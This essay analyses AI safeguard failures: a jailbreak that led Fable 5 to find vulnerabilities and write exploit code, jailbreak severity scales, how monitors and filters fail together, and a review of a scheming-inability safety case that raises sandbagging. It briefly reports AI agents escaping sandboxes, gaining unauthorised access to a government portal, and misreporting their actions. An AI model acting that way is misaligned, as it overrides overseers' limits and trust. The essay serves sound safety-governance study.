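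Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for all users and left its other models available.

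The government cited its national security authorities. Anthropic reported that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter analysis, suggests the concern was that a jailbroken frontier model could give offensive hacking abilities to people who would misuse them. That is a plausible reason to act, but it is an outsider's interpretation of the decision.

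An export control was a poor way to deal with a broken filter, because it restricts who may receive a technology, and an American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner. The directive stopped everyone from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had deliberately given weaker safeguards.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the report, and Anthropic trained a filter against the method it described. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July after an absence of nineteen days. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.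 It did not say whether any of this was a condition of lifting the controls.

### How good Anthropic's evidence was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the bypass, and most of the published evidence about it comes from Anthropic. The company reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It asked eight other models to write the exploit code, and all of them did, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method. If the flaws were so simple that any model could find them, they could not show whether the same prompts would have made Fable 5 find difficult ones.

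Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because, in its view, the model's answers stayed within the safety margin and amounted to routine defensive work. The exploit code does not fit this description well. Anthropic's fuller account of its filters, published in early July, listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. This exploit was easy, so the harm was probably small, but the filter had let through a kind of output it was meant to stop. Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention the exploit code.

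When the new filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's method over 99% of the time. It also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim that it had.

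The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new filter raised extra false alarms after users had already complained about the first version. If the bypass gave access only to harmless work, Anthropic made its product worse for little gain in safety, but if closing the gap justified the extra false alarms, the bypass mattered more than Anthropic had suggested. The filter may have restored a safety margin by blocking requests that Anthropic knew were mostly harmless, which would reconcile the two, but the company would hardly have done this so quickly without the directive.

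Better independent evidence came on 29 July, when the research non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four models' safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes testing each model with 1,500 attacks that combined publicly documented jailbreak techniques. Researchers guided 500 of them, and a program assembled the rest at random. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons.

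| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards only with those of its predecessor, so this result supports Anthropic more than Anthropic's own tests could. But FAR.AI used a basic set of attacks, and a more inventive attacker might succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol also had no failures in FAR.AI's test, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks.

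Anthropic later reduced the burden on legitimate users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked. For approved testers, the company now relies more on verifying the user and less on the filter's classification of each request. Anthropic tested the access levels on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten simulated multi-stage attacks, attempting each five times. Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level, meant for defenders, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the middle level, meant for authorised testers who simulate attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the test did not involve jailbreaks.

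### Whether a narrow bypass justifies a recall

Anthropic's main argument against recalling Fable 5, a model with hundreds of millions of users, was that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

The premise that no safeguard is perfect is sound. Resilient Cyber cites a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. But the proof establishes only that some bypass exists, not how long an attacker would need to find one, and FAR.AI's figures show that this time varies enormously between models. The impossibility of a perfect safeguard is a reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't show that a particular safeguard is good enough.

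The breadth of a jailbreak is also an incomplete measure of its danger. AI Frontiers argues that a limited jailbreak can still be dangerous if it is aimed at a high-risk field. An attacker who wants to break into one bank needs only one method that works against that bank. And when a bypass is first discovered, nobody knows how narrow it is. Amazon's researchers had shown a few easy examples, and the filter protected a model that Anthropic itself considered the best in the world at this kind of attack. Switching a model off for a few days does limited and mostly reversible damage, but the damage from a successful attack on a power grid might be irreversible.

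This is a reasonable case for a short precautionary suspension while independent testers find out how far a bypass goes, but a much weaker one for a nineteen-day suspension with no published standard for ending it. One milder option was to ask Anthropic to block more security requests on Fable 5 until the new filter was ready, which would have left the model available for the great majority of other uses. The government had no public scale to guide its choice, such as the FDA's classes of recall. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Its complaint about the procedure is convincing even if one doubts its account of the bypass.

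OpenAI avoided such a dispute over GPT-4o because it had a previous version ready, so users kept a working product throughout, and because anyone could see the flattery in their own conversations. Anthropic had no earlier version of Fable 5 to restore, and ordinary users could not judge whether the filter was still adequate. A developer in that position has good reason to keep selling and little public pressure to stop, so leaving the decision entirely to the developer would be a mistake. The government acted fast, but it did not publish the evidence others needed to judge whether it was right.

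### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners it drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

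- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor may raise it, for example, if the developer has no prospect of a quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

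In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses a similar scale. The Forum calls the four factors capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and scores each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that the scale strongly resembles Anthropic's draft but says the publication could not confirm that one came from the other. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

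Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how the Forum's scoring works. In the narrow one, an expert with a privileged test account leads a model, step by step, to find a flaw in one program slightly faster than existing tools would. The method works on nothing else. The universal one is a short prompt that makes a model find new flaws and write malware as well as it could without safeguards. A researcher discovers it using a very large computing budget and tells only the developer, but someone posts it online a month later.

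| Factor (0–3) | Narrow | Universal, while secret | Universal, once public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 12 |

Another assessor might dispute the narrow jailbreak's score of 1 for capability gain. The public version of the universal jailbreak has the highest possible total, which makes it critical. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's draft rates a similar example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, as CJS-4. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal had a capability gain of zero and would be CJS-0.

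### Patching a safeguard or demoting it

Both versions of the scale are meant to help developers decide how quickly to respond. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the highest severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a way to rank risks and decide which to fix first. Anthropic's draft contains no level at which a developer should suspend a model or stop relying on a filter in its safety case, and published descriptions of the Forum's version mention none either.

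A score would be a poor basis for demotion anyway, because it measures the harm a jailbreak makes possible and only indirectly reflects how badly the safeguard failed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model's behaviour and the weakness in its safeguards would be the same.

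Suppose a developer learns that one prompt gets past every filter on a weak model. The model can do nothing that free tools can't, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the developer has no urgent reason to fix it. If the developer puts the same filters on a far more capable model a year later, it will be relying on a safeguard it already knows is broken. The Forum warns that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless or safe to ignore, but a developer that looked only at the scores could easily miss the problem.

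Assessors also score jailbreaks one at a time. A filter with twenty minor bypasses in a month might deserve less trust than a filter with one serious bypass that the developer fixes in a day. The rule about jailbreaks with no quick fix comes closest to a test for demotion, because a weakness that the developer cannot repair will keep undermining any claim based on the filter. In the draft, though, that rule only raises the severity level.

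Unlike the newer scales, 0din's older *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes account of how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that beats one security filter may exploit a mistake in that filter, but one that beats ten companies' filters suggests that the whole approach is weak, much as reviewers found when they broke published defences of many designs. Developers deciding whether to demote a type of safeguard would need this information more than they would need to know how easy the jailbreak is to find.

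The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that all such scores ignore the setting in which a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. The objection is fair, though the newsletter's author also has an interest, because he helped found a rival scale, AIVSS, and recommends that the work be done there.

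The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has already had the first of these problems. For years the US government set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. Its cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision procedure that uses such facts. AI developers have a draft of a similar score, but no similar decision procedure.

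## Revising a safety case when a technique it relies on fails

To decide whether a model that relied on a broken filter is still safe enough to offer, the developer has to go back to the safety case and work out how much of the argument is left. A sensible order of work is:

1. Record the failure as a defeater.
2. Find every claim that depends on the technique, including claims about other models.
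3. Recalculate the support that remains.
4. Limit the use of the affected models in the meantime.
5. Decide whether they may stay in operation.
6. Add new safeguards or evidence.
7. Have somebody else review the revised case.

### The procedure in an invented example

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A filter misses 5% of the attempts, which leaves 50. A monitor misses 20% of those, which leaves 10. Staff who review suspicious accounts miss 50% of those, so 5 succeed. The developer's safety case allows up to 10. Then a jailbreak spreads online, and the filter's miss rate rises to 60%.

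The developer first records the jailbreak as a defeater of the claim that the filter misses only 5% of attempts. The record should include the filter's version, the evidence of the failure, the date, and what would resolve the doubt about the claim, such as a retest against the new jailbreak. Staff also need to protect the logs, since they may later need them to work out when the failure began. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended keeping records of AI agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards.

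Next, the developer looks for everything that depends on the filter. The claim about its miss rate supports the claim that few attempts succeed, which supports the top-level claim that the model is safe to offer. The same filter may protect other models, whose safety cases are in separate documents. A model's paperwork can also depend on the filter indirectly. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets developers do less paperwork for a model if they can show that it is about as safe as an earlier reference model, or safer. If the reference model relied on the broken filter, the later model's exemption is in doubt too. The same problem arises when a medical device was cleared because it resembled one that has since been recalled.

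*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes a shared registry of verified safety cases and software that would keep each risk linked to the safeguards against it and their test results. With these links, a developer could quickly list the claims affected by the filter's failure instead of relying on staff to remember where they used it.

The third step is arithmetic in this example. Of 1,000 attempts, 600 now get past the filter, 120 get past the monitor and 60 succeed. That is six times the limit, even though the monitor and the reviewers work as well as before. If the developer did not know the filter's new miss rate, it should assume that the filter stops nothing, which gives 100 successes. Many safety cases contain no such numbers, so the developer has to judge whether the remaining evidence would have been enough by itself. Under the strict method that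 Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied in 2025, the unresolved defeater would leave even the top-level claim unsupported.

The developer could temporarily limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked. If this cut the number of harmful attempts to 150 a month, 9 would succeed. The true number may be higher, because attackers who go to the trouble of passing an identity check could be more skilled than average. When a jailbreak is already circulating, the developer should impose limits on the first day, before searching for claims that depend on the failed technique.

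After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools able to reach the internet, Help Net Security reports. It then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, which was sensible because pausing everything would also have stopped the research needed to end the pause.

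The developer must then decide whether the model may stay in operation. Companies that sign the EU Code promise to continue only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. In the example, the developer cannot justify offering the model to everyone but can justify the restricted version, if its estimate of 150 attempts is sound. The filter's failure does not justify raising the limit from 10 successes to 60 just to meet it, if 60 were unacceptable before.

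Suppose the developer next installs a better monitor, which misses only 3% of the attempts that get past the filter. Of the 600 attempts, 18 now get past the monitor and 9 succeed, so the developer can lift the restriction. But if the filter's miss rate rose from 60% to 67%, the number of successes would exceed 10 again. The revised case also depends on the broken filter to stop 400 attempts a month. Without the filter, 15 attempts would succeed. To keep the filter running without relying on it, the developer would need a monitor that misses no more than 2%.

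OpenAI took several of these steps after the long-running model failed in ways its tests had not captured. It paused access, then used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It also gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

Finally, somebody who did not write the revised case should review it. The reviewer needs to see what changed and why, so the developer should keep the old version and a log of the changes.

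| Situation (invented numbers) | Attempts | Past the filter | Past the monitor | Successes | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety case | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Filter misses 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 120 | 60 | No |
| Same, with checked customers only | 150 | 90 | 18 | 9 | Yes |
| Same, open to all, with a monitor that misses 3% | 1,000 | 600 | 18 | 9 | Yes |
| Same, but the monitor shares the filter's weakness and misses 80% | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 240 | No |

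### When safeguards share a weakness

The last row of the table shows a common-cause failure, which could happen if the developer trained the filter and the monitor on the same examples of attacks. A prompt that disguises a hacking request as routine maintenance could then get past both. If the monitor misses 80% of what the filter misses, 480 of the 600 attempts get past both and 240 succeed.

The correct calculation is:

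successes = attempts × P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter missed) × P(review misses, given that both missed)

Developers can easily use the monitor's average miss rate over all attempts when they should use its miss rate on the attempts that get past the filter. The two rates are equal only if the monitor misses the same share of those attempts as of the rest.

The safety case could have been wrong from the start. Suppose the developer had measured the first monitor on all 1,000 attempts and found that it missed 200, or 20%. Those 200 could include 40 of the 50 attempts that the filter missed. The monitor would then have missed 80% of the attempts that got past the filter, and 20 would have succeeded each month, twice the limit, even before anyone published a jailbreak. The safety case's conclusion would have been false even though every miss rate in it was a correct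 average.

The better monitor's overall miss rate could obscure the same problem. If it missed 30 of the 1,000 attempts (3%), all 30 might be among the 600 that got past the filter, and 15 would then succeed. The developer therefore has to test the monitor on attempts that use the new jailbreak and have beaten the filter. The account review needs a similar test, because if reviewers look only at accounts the monitor has flagged, they will catch nothing that it missed.

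Developers often answer worries about a broken safeguard by pointing to defence in depth. In November 2026 OpenAI said of its own layers, "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm". The others help less if they tend to fail at the same time, and counting the layers doesn't show whether they will. In the invented example, three layers were enough with one monitor and far from enough with another.

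Using safeguards that work differently can reduce the risk. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes guards that depend on AI from guards that engineers can build and check by conventional means. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it leaves. The navigation system can do this without interpreting what the AI is doing. Cutting a model off from the internet offers similar protection. A filter against misuse is harder to build this way, because recognising a harmful request in ordinary language usually takes another AI model, which may have the same weaknesses.

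### Dynamic safety cases and their limits

In the example, the developer learned of the failure because a jailbreak spread online. A dynamic safety case is meant to give earlier warning. The developer updates it throughout the system's life and connects some of its claims to live measurements, so that a bad measurement prompts a revision. Feakins and colleagues point out that established safety engineering already maintains a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement, and they criticise much of the work on AI for concentrating on release. Safety engineers use the term "shelf-ware" for a case that nobody reads after approval.

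The live measurements are called safety performance indicators. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Johansson and Koopman's definition of them as metrics that set a threshold on the validity of a claim in the case. In their example, the critical claim is that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim supporting it is that the car keeps at least one metre away from them. By measuring that distance, engineers can find problems before anyone is hurt. If one car often comes closer than a metre, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if cars across the fleet do so, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

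For the invented AI model, the filter's miss rate on a fresh set of attacks each week would be a useful leading indicator, which warns of possible trouble ahead. With the original monitor and account review, the limit of 10 successes allows the filter to miss up to 10% of attempts. The developer could set the threshold for investigating at 8%, while the safety case still held. The number of harmful successes that investigators discover afterwards would be a lagging indicator, which shows how well the safeguards have been working.

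A breach of the threshold does not prove that the model is unsafe, and the developer may only need to adjust the filter. But if the doubt extends from the lesser claim to a critical one, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the safety case itself deficient. The developer then has to repair the argument, not just slightly lower its confidence in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that checking a system while it runs requires reliable information about the world, which is sometimes unavailable. For example, a self-driving car's guard cannot keep the car away from a pedestrian its sensors have not detected. An AI developer has the same difficulty with misuse because it does not know which harmful requests its filter has missed. The weekly test in the example would cover only attacks the testers had thought of, so its results could look normal while attackers used a new one.

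The checks also make the system more complicated and can cause failures of their own. A car's emergency braking must react to real hazards without stopping for imaginary ones, and it covers only some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. An automatic rule that switches off an AI model whenever an indicator crosses a threshold could likewise interrupt a hospital's work over a false alarm, so the developer needs to plan the response to an indicator as carefully as the measurement itself.

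Rare disasters pose a harder problem because no realistic number of tests or months of normal operation could confirm that their rates are low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby note that aircraft and cars need fatal accident rates of around one in a billion. They suggest that threats to human existence might call for one in a trillion, though they call such figures speculative. They also warn that learning from failures is unsuitable for irreversible harms. Indicators can still help by revealing near misses.

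*A Structured Approach* notes that suppliers may update a model without notice, so a company that builds products on a supplier's model may no longer be using the one its safety case describes. The company can rerun its tests regularly, but it will always revise its case late unless the supplier tells it about changes and failures.

### What outside reviewers found in a Google DeepMind case

A developer that revises its own safety case has reasons to find the revision convincing, so outside reviewers can help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who want to show that it is safe.

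DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers thought that DeepMind had not established the first part. It rested on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found no real evidence for this in the safety case. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of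 over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not exceptional stealth.

The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. That incident caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate sabotage. Even so, a model attempting sabotage might need to get only one bad change past its overseers.

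On the second part, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show stealth at the level of top humans on DeepMind's tasks. They judged that the tests only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. The stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested, so several could be wrong for the same reason, just as safeguards can fail together. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

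Other problems concerned the case as a whole. DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself but maintained that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody could accept those risks while the defeaters remained unresolved.

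They also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. This matters particularly for an argument from inability, because developers are trying to make their models more capable. Situational awareness is useful in a product, so DeepMind could undermine its safety case just by improving Gemini. Stating in advance what would invalidate the case makes it easier to revise, because the developer has less room to argue later that the new evidence does not count.

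Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with little input from DeepMind, which gave a clarification at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. Some documents they did not find may exist but be unpublished. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Their findings are therefore good evidence that the published case would not justify a high-stakes deployment, but not that Gemini was dangerous.

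A single round of comments took about four months of one person's time. A developer with a broken filter on a live product cannot wait that long, which is another reason to impose interim limits early. Reviewers could work faster if they already knew the system and could question the developer directly. They could also reject an incomplete case immediately, an option Barrett and colleagues mention, instead of filling in the missing parts themselves.

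### Duties to revise a safety case

Few rules require developers to keep a safety case, but some require similar documents. Under the EU Code, a developer of a general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much as Barrett and colleagues recommend. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the Commission's powers to enforce these rules, including recalling models, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

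Developers who sign the Code must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
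- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the tests or the risk assessment, or materially improve testing methods.

A failed technique can therefore trigger an update even if the model is unchanged and nobody has been harmed. The fifth ground clearly covers a discredited test. It also covers a broken filter if the failure makes the risk assessment materially wrong, and the first ground applies if the developer listed such a failure in advance. A minor bypass that leaves the justification intact would not require an update.

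The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", a vague deadline that could let a slow company take months. Once the company has approved the update, it has five business days to give it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The EU sets stricter deadlines for reporting a failure that has already caused serious harm than for the update that might have prevented it. If a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must normally send a first report within five days of learning of that involvement. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days.

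The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. One exception is when the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A filter can fail while all of these stay the same, so developers cannot rely on the six-month update to reveal the failure. A regular deadline still helps catch gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to report at the time.

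OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Code's main trigger, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its examples of reasons for an update include further training that changes a model's abilities, riskier uses of the model, and serious incidents, but not a broken safeguard or a discredited test, although the general wording would cover both. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, which is a looser exception than the Code's. OpenAI may also run smaller evaluations when it has reason to think that a model's risks have changed, but it does not commit to doing so.

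The same document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI says it will assess the framework at least every twelve months and report critical safety incidents as the applicable laws require. The assessment covers the company's general procedures, not the safety argument for a particular model. For models outside the EU's rules, the framework does not commit OpenAI to revising a model's report when a safeguard fails.

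In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a more ambitious proposal, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though the company called that an aspiration and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development.

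Some of the September guidelines would make a failing technique a reason to stop. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. It also wants urgent alerts about a model's behaviour to pause the training run automatically. The threshold for test recognition is close to a safety performance indicator, because it measures whether the tests still provide good evidence.

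The table shows how these duties would apply to the broken filter in the invented example if the developer had released the model and made the same commitments as OpenAI.

| Duty | What triggers it | Would the broken filter trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: update the Model Report | The justification is materially undermined | Yes, because 60 successes far exceed the limit of 10 |
| EU Code: six-monthly update | The calendar | Not if the model itself is unchanged |
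| EU Code: report a serious incident | Serious harm or a serious breach | Only if an attack caused one |
| OpenAI's framework: update the Model Report | The justification is materially undermined | Yes, for a model under the EU's AI Act |
| OpenAI's framework: six-monthly decision | The calendar | Not if the model's capabilities have not materially changed |
| OpenAI's framework: assessment of the framework, including for California | The calendar, at least every twelve months | Not by itself |
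| OpenAI's September guidelines | A reinforcement learning run is about to continue | No, because they do not cover released models |

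## What the cases share, and why withdrawal is often slow

The table compares the main cases from medicine, cryptography and AI. Times run from the first evidence of failure to the main response. The cases are well documented but not a random sample, so they can more easily cast doubt on an explanation for delay than prove one.

| What failed | What revealed it | Who decided | First evidence to action | Who was told | Dependent decisions reopened? | Substitute? |
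|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of 462 medicines | Mostly case reports | Regulators or manufacturers | Median 6 years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Makena's benefit | A second trial | FDA commissioner and chief scientist | 4 years 1 month | The public | Yes, eight generics lost approval | No approved drug |
| Recalled medical devices | Manufacturers, in 96% of recalls | Manufacturers | Unknown overall | Direct customers | Not automatically | Unknown |
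| SHA-1 signatures | A published attack | NIST; browser makers on the web | About 1 year to first instruction, 8–9 to the ban | Federal agencies and the public | Partly, through "legacy" status | Yes, SHA-2 |
| Defensive distillation | An adaptive attack | Nobody | Never withdrawn; designers conceded after 10 months | Readers of later papers | Unknown | Partial, adversarial training |
| OpenAI's text classifier | OpenAI's own error rates | OpenAI | Under 6 months | Visitors to the original web page | Unknown | None from OpenAI |
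| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's audit | OpenAI | Unknown; 18 months after launch | The public | Unknown | Yes, but also flawed |
| Anthropic's tests for automated AI research | Opus 4.6 reached most cutoffs | Anthropic | Before the model's release | Readers of its system card | Unknown | Weak, a staff survey |
| OpenAI's sandboxes | Agents reached the internet | OpenAI | Nearly 8 weeks | The public | Partly, OpenAI reassessed paused work | Partial, stronger isolation and monitors |
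| Checks on the GPT-4o update | Users' reactions | OpenAI | 3–4 days after release | The public | Unknown | Yes, the previous version |
| Claude Fable 5's filters | Amazon's bypass | US government | At most 3 days | The public | Partly, the order covered Mythos 5 | No earlier version |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (weakening) | Tests by OpenAI and UK AISI | Nobody yet | Still in use | The public | Unknown | None ready |

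### Why some decisions were fast

GPT-4o and Fable 5 were withdrawn quickly partly because they ran on their developers' own servers, so a single decision reached every copy. But OpenAI's sandboxes also ran on its own systems, and between May and early July different staff each saw part of the problem without anyone treating it as a reason to end the tests. By contrast, anyone who used GPT-4o could see the flattery, and a government forced the decision on Fable 5.

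Anthropic stopped relying on its tests for automated AI research in the same assessment in which Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It acted without proof of danger because it already treated unresolved doubt as a reason for more caution. NIST took about a year to respond to the attack on SHA-1, but it still acted more than ten years before anyone published a collision.

OpenAI made another quick decision in late September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and that it would go ahead with a task without asking permission. The tests worked, so OpenAI dropped the model but kept the technique. The decision was easier than a recall because no customer depended on the new model yet and its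 predecessor was less than a month old.

### Testing the explanations for delay

The lack of an owner explains well why defensive distillation was never withdrawn, since nobody had the authority to withdraw it. But Makena and OpenAI's sandboxes both had clear owners. Ownership seems necessary for reliance to end definitively, but it doesn't guarantee that reliance will end quickly.

Missing records explain poor follow-up better than they explain slow decisions. The FDA could end eight generic approvals in a day because it knew which ones depended on Makena's approval. Nobody has a similar list of the safety decisions that relied on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI still abandoned the test.

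Withdrawal may also be slow because developers judge their own safeguards, but the evidence for this is more mixed. OpenAI was too lenient about its sandboxes, but it also judged its own work when it reversed the GPT-4o update and dropped the text classifier. Makena's manufacturer did not have the final say, yet that case took over four years, partly because the company was entitled to a hearing. Self-judgement probably does most harm when outsiders cannot see the failure. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and the prime minister made this public only on 23 September. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government later called the disclosure inadequate.

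A substitute made it easier to withdraw the GPT-4o update, and the lack of one gave Makena's defenders an argument for keeping it. But SHA-1 stayed in use for years after SHA-2 became available, while Fable 5 went off the market at once, although there was no earlier version to replace it. A substitute makes withdrawal easier for users, but people still need a reason to act quickly.

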